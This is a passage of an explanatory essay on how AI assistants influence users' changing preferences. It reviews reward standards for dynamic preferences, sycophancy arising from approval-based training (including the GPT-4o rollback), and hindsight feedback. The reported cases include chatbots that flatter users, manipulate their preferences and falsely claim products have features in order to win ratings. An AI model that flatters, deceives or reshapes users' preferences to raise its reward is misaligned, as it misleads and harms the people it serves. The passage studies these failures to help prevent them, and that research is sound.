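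Others hold that tools should behave predictably, because people struggle to learn what an assistant can do if its behavior keeps changing. Jo and colleagues answer that their assistant would show its reasoning about the stage of the task, and that an assistant which always writes a finished draft isn't very predictable either, since users can't tell whether the draft will suit their current needs. This reply works only if the assistant usually guesses the stage correctly. Wrong guesses are better visible than hidden, but users who have to correct the stage before every answer will probably prefer the simpler tool.

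The hardest objection is that an assistant should save people effort. Users like short prompts and fast answers, and they may abandon an assistant that makes them reflect. Jo and colleagues accept that this conflict is real, and say developers have to decide when to comply at once and when to work against a user's short-term habits. Comments from DiscoverLLM's users suggest that the conflict is milder when the assistant produces something straight away. People complained that the prompted model was slow to get started, but they liked that DiscoverLLM could create something from the beginning and still offer alternatives. The remaining worry is that the first output will influence everything that follows.

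### Do early drafts narrow what people write?

DiscoverLLM's simulator can't test whether a model's drafts change what users want. The simulated user's tree of goals never changes, so an unsuitable draft wastes a turn but can't make the user want something else. Training in the simulator therefore doesn't reward a model for avoiding anchoring people. The evidence has to come from experiments with people, which so far address the question only indirectly.

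Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, for example that severe daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to write at least three ideas of their own first. Those who started on their own had more ideas by the end, and their ideas shared less wording with the model's. They also felt more ownership of the result.

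This result fits the view that early AI output narrows people's thinking, but the study's design made it more likely. The second group had to produce three ideas without the model, which would lower the similarity even if seeing the model's ideas had no effect on anyone's thinking. They also spent longer on the task, about 710 seconds on average compared with 575. The participants were listing arguments for a claim someone else had chosen, so the study shows little about whether a draft changes what a writer wants to say.

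Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, studied drafts more directly, using keystroke records from 869 sessions in which people revised the abstract of a computer science paper. Some people received the original abstract and others received an AI-written one for the same paper. The AI abstracts started out clearer about who did what and had simpler sentences, but their sentences connected less well. These differences remained after an average of about 270 edits per session.

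The starting draft clearly influenced the final text. But the human abstracts also persisted, which suggests that drafts in general have this effect, not only AI drafts. The editors also had a reason to change little, because they were rewarded if reviewers accepted their version, and the reviewers were checking that it was faithful to the original. The editors did not start with a message of their own, so the study can't show that a draft replaced one.

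Da Silva and colleagues found that, among editors with at least a master's degree, those who knew an abstract came from AI restructured it less, by 16 percentage points, and replaced more words and phrases than those who didn't know. Labeling text as AI-generated may therefore make people more critical of its wording but less likely to change its structure.

A better test would adapt the earlier imagined experiment with plain and lyrical first drafts, but add a group that sees no draft and let everyone write whatever they liked. It should also measure how much the final texts vary from person to person, because a shared starting point could make many writers' texts more alike without any of them noticing. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) makes this kind of measurement by comparing the similarity among people's final texts with the similarity among the AI's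 first full drafts. To find out whether the writers were worse off, researchers would also have to ask them again some weeks later.

In the meantime, there is some reason to show several options instead of one. Kim and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Steven Dow and others, in which designers who developed several prototypes in parallel produced better and more varied work. An assistant could offer the essay writer three short openings in different tones before writing a full draft. The writer would have something to react to, and no single version would become the default. But all three openings would still come from the assistant, and the writer might never think of a different one.

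## Goals that change, and assistants that change them

Suppose an essay writer starts out wanting plain prose, works with an assistant that tends to write lyrically, and a month later prefers lyrical prose. The assistant did badly by the writer's original preference but well by the new one. Both judgements are sincere and come from the same person, so asking the writer doesn't settle which one should count in training.

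People also change their judgements for simpler reasons. The writer may have learned that the course's examiners dislike ornament, or may have been tired on one of the two days. In those cases, one judgement is better informed or more careful than the other. When someone's taste has changed, neither judgement has to be a mistake.

### A two-step example

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every action with one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the function change. In its model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), a person's "cognitive state" includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same action can therefore score differently under different reward functions,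 and if no policy is best under all of them, someone has to decide which ones count.

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. His reaction to the first showing scores −100, and his reaction to each later one scores 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will score higher by converting him than by leaving him alone if it has at least three steps.

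A shorter example, with invented numbers, shows the problem from both sides. A writer brings an essay to an assistant in two sessions. Each time, the assistant can do the light edit the writer asked for, which is worth 0, or it can add something extra. The writer dislikes the extra at first (−1) but wants it once they have had it (+2). If the assistant adds it both times, the scores are:

| Scored by | Session 1 | Session 2 | Total |
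|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's earlier preference | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| The writer's later preference | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| The preference held at the time | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Suppose the extra is lavish praise. The writer wanted honest comments and at first found the praise useless, but got used to it and now feels let down without it. Scoring by the later preference gives the assistant 4 points for making the writer dependent on flattery.

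Now suppose the extra is pushing the writer to rethink the essay's structure. The writer resents this in the first session, then sees the value of serious revision and wants more of it. Scoring by the earlier preference gives the assistant −2, so training would teach it to correct the commas and leave the structure alone.

The two stories have identical numbers, so a formula that uses only those numbers can't reward the second assistant without also rewarding the first. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose case looks quite different if the AI is introducing him to something worthwhile.

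Averaging the two preferences still requires someone to choose their weights. If the later preference has weight w, the extra scores 4w − 2(1 − w), which is positive whenever w is above one third. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes how hard it is to say how much a person's past, present and future selves should each count.

### Eight candidate standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count. The table applies them to the writer, treating the light edit as the equivalent of doing nothing and assuming that the writer's taste would have stayed the same without the extra:

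| Standard | How it scores the assistant | Best action in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the preference held at that step | Add the extra | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step by the last preference | Add the extra | Ignores any objection the person has since dropped |
| Initial reward | Every step by the first preference | Edit only | Can lock people into their starting preferences |
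| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Edit only | Gives up on helping people develop further than they would alone |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Edit only | May leave the AI very little it can do |
| Myopic | Only the next step | Edit only | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged | By one preference that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the preference | Somebody has to choose it |
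| ParetoUD | Must do at least as well as inaction by every preference the person could come to have | Edit only | Often permits only inaction |

Under initial reward, an assistant gains nothing by changing a user's preferences, since the change will not affect its score. But how safe this is depends largely on when developers record those preferences. If they ask the writer after a month of flattery, they will record a preference for more flattery. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the wishes of a user, Charlie, at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie was about to question them. Asking him again later might not help, because by then he may only repeat what the chatbot has reinforced.

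Initial reward can also lead an AI to change someone in a way they will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but being one would not make him happy. An assistant scored by that ambition would urge him to become a poet and to continue, however miserable he was.

Shortening the period over which the assistant collects reward helps prevent some kinds of influence. Converting Bob increases reward only from the third step, so a system that looks two steps ahead has no incentive to start. But a system with a short horizon also ignores delayed harms. Clickbait gets an immediate click and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks far enough ahead will avoid it.

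Carroll and colleagues propose the most cautious standard, ParetoUD. It allows an assistant to influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as well off as without the assistant. This rules out the flattery, but also the push to revise, because the writer's earlier self objects to both. They suggest that if nothing an AI could do would meet the standard, that may be a reason to reconsider building it. They conclude that developers must either accept a great deal of inaction or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

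### Training on approval

Existing training methods already use some of these standards without stating them. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems that maximise clicks to real-time reward, and RLHF for language models to final reward, because labellers judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore get a high rating by persuading the labeller that it is good, through flattery, an air of authority or leaving out bad news. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons depend on simplifications. A single response is also unlikely to change what a labeller values, though it can easily change what the labeller believes about its quality. The comparison with final reward fits better when the ratings come from people who use an assistant every day.

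On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to the company's account that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

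The update had done well in checks before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The case is strong evidence that a developer can regret releasing a model that users liked in a trial. It is weaker evidence against the thumbs ratings, because the update combined several changes.

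Paid labellers also tend to reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. But human approval can't be the only cause of sycophancy, since preference training also increased it in Olmo 3, whose preference data came almost entirely from other models.

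*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how sycophancy affects users. The researchers first measured how common it was in 11 models, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

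They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined being the person seeking advice, who then received either a sycophantic or a more critical AI response. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two assistants over eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic condition differed from the other, with the first two rows in points on a seven-point scale:

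| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. So the assistant that made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise got better ratings. A model trained on those ratings would learn to be more sycophantic.

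Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model this way, and they measured the effects right after the conversation, so their results don't show whether anyone later regretted it. They also compared two assistants, so part of the gap may have come from the critical one making people doubt themselves, which would also be influence, though perhaps of a better kind. An exploratory analysis supports that reading, since the sycophantic assistant was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

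### Feedback in hindsight

If ratings given on the spot are misleading, developers could wait until users know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this idea with chatbots that give advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see which products have it. The customer's actual benefit is:

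- 0 if they buy nothing
- −1 if they buy a product without the feature
- the cheapest suitable price divided by the price they paid, if they buy a product with it

If the cheapest 8K television costs $800 and the customer buys one for $1,000, the benefit is 0.8.

The researchers first trained chatbots on ratings given at the end of each conversation by a language model playing the customer. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose, but the actual benefit to them fell until it was negative. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. A customer who believed this would be satisfied when rating the conversation and discover the error only after the television arrived.

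The proposed remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), adds a step before the rating. The simulated customer makes a decision, a separately prompted language model simulates the result, and the judge rates the conversation knowing both. The chatbot can still talk a customer into buying the wrong television, but the judge will then see that the television lacks the feature the customer wanted. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, because its claims can't affect the simulated facts.

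Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They rated the chatbot once after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. The regret rate is the share of buyers who chose to return it:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
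| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

These differences are large and could not have been seen in the immediate ratings. The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. On a separate benchmark, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the hindsight version 0.667.

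Hindsight works for customers who wrongly predict how satisfied they will be. The researchers gave each participant a fixed requirement, so nobody's goal could change, and the formal argument for hindsight also assumes fixed goals. Where goals do change, hindsight has the same weakness as final reward. If a simulation showed Bob's life a year after his conversion, and Bob the conspiracy theorist rated it, he would approve. Hindsight would also do little for an essay writer who has come to depend on praise, unless the simulated future included someone who read the essay and disliked it.

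Later judgements can be unreliable even when nobody has tried to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour.

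Carelessness doesn't explain all of this. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and agreement between these models fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew. Many people also relied on fewer facts about the patients as the study went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later choices, or they may have been tired, in which case their earlier choices are better evidence of what they think. The choices alone don't show which is true, and Keswani and colleagues recommend also collecting people's reasons.

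These figures are a useful baseline for studying assistants. If 15% of users reverse a preference a week after talking to an assistant, that doesn't show the assistant changed their minds, because a similar share might have reversed it anyway.

### Keeping preferences as the target

One response is that preferences are still the right target and developers only need to measure them better. They could ask after users have seen the consequences, ask more than once, and ask for reasons. A more ambitious version would have the assistant aim at what users would want if they knew more or had thought for longer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes such informed preferences as a partial solution. They deal well with mistakes but not with real changes of taste, because a person can be fully informed both before and after one.

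An assistant that acts on its prediction of what a better-informed user would want may paternalistically override what the actual user asked for. It can usually avoid this by supplying the missing information instead. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, for example, told customers that none of the three televisions had 8K resolution and left the decision to them. Similarly, an assistant could tell the essay writer that the examiners dislike ornament, then write the lyrical version if the writer still wants it.

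This reply doesn't cover people who ask an assistant to hold them to a decision. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or break a promise she asked for because she expected to make such a request. Better measurement would reveal both preferences but would not settle which has authority.

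OpenAI's rule for the impulsive buyer of sweets is that the assistant should check once and then comply. That seems right for a chocolate cake, but less clearly right for someone who has asked for help to stop gambling, since a person who feels the urge to gamble will easily confirm.

### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think the target itself is wrong. They argue that preferences exist in layers, from passing wants to lasting values, that they change over time, and that people form them partly through the tools they use. An assistant will therefore influence its users whatever its developers intend, and the developers' task is to govern that influence. Formally, the assistant should maximise its best estimate of the user's well-being within five limits:

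- **Inner coherence.** It should avoid setting the user's short-term wants against their longer-term commitments.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, the user should not wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence.** It should not move the user's preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It should not worsen factual errors on which the user's preferences depend.
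- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain it is about what the user wants, the more it should keep their options open.

These limits can distinguish the two stories about the writer, which the eight standards cannot do. Lavish praise breaches epistemic integrity because it gives the writer a false belief about how good the essay is, while sound criticism corrects such a belief. Reflective endorsement alone could not distinguish the stories, because it uses the user's final preferences, and a writer who has come to love praise might endorse everything that happened.

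Bounded influence is harder to defend as written. In simplified form, it requires that

sum over time of distance(preferences with the assistant, preferences under a baseline) ≤ B

where the baseline might be very little intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Suppose an assistant permanently raises a writer's liking for revision by 0.3 above the baseline, and B is 3. The distance adds 0.3 in every session, so the total goes over the limit in the eleventh, even if the writer's preferences stopped moving after the first. Any lasting change will exceed the limit eventually, however welcome it is. Limiting the size of each new change would fit the stated purpose better. Kanwal and Tran call their mathematics a sketch and leave the measures and limits open, and they have not tested the approach on users.

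They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, but their own approach is easier to criticise as paternalistic. Someone has to decide how much an adult may change under an assistant's influence, and a person who wants an assistant to transform their writing may resent a developer's limit on that change. Kanwal and Tran go further and say that an assistant may sometimes have to intervene, for example when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

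Kanwal and Tran reply that no neutral option exists, because an assistant without explicit limits still shapes its users in whatever direction its reward happens to favour. Explicit limits at least let people see and criticise the choices behind them, and Kanwal and Tran say that their own limits are not the only correct ones. They also want stricter requirements only for systems with more influence over people. Their argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that doing what users ask leaves them unchanged, but it doesn't show that developers should choose the limits. Users could set some limits themselves, though an assistant might influence those choices too.

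### Standards for the assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a general-purpose assistant should be aligned with the standards of its role, as people expect of a good human assistant, rather than with preferences. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors accept that a preference score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. A general assistant, in their view, should treat its idea of what the user wants as uncertain and help the user choose between incomparable options without pretending to know which is best. It should also let the user's values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them, and it should respect other people.

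They argue that current practice is already close to this. Labellers in RLHF usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than say what they personally want. Their judgements teach a model to meet a standard, which developers could make explicit and improve.

Judging an assistant by the standards of a role also helps with the writer's case. An editor who praises every draft is a bad editor, even if clients love it, because a good one may have to push for a better structure when the client grumbles. People apply such standards to tutors and doctors too, without a general theory of which changes in a person are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues find some hope in this.

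But a chat assistant plays many roles, sometimes in one conversation. A writer who shares an essay about a brother's addiction may want editing or comfort, and praise that would be flattery from an editor can be ordinary kindness from a friend. The standard also requires distinguishing acceptable influence from manipulation, which Zhi-Xuan and co-authors admit is hard.

Their claim that a person's values can take priority over the person's immediate requests raises a problem of paternalism, because an assistant could use it to refuse almost anything. They answer that the role includes respect for autonomy, so the assistant should help users make an informed choice without trying to optimise their lives for them. They allow it to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person in anger, and to refuse to do the harm itself, but those cases concern other people. On food, a good human assistant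 would probably remind Alice of what she had asked for and might well then place the order, much as OpenAI's rules suggest. The role gives no firm answer when two of a user's own values conflict.

They also want everyone with a stake in a role to help negotiate its standards, so that a developer doesn't set them alone. This partly answers the objection, since users would have a say in the standards. It may not satisfy someone who disagrees with the result and wants an assistant that does as it is told.

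Developers would still have to train on people's judgements of whether a response meets the standard, and flattery can affect those judgements too. The judges may need to be different people from those who receive the responses. In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers who thought the model seemed off were applying something like a standard for the role, while the users in the trial were reporting what they liked. OpenAI followed the users and later said it should have paid more attention to the testers.
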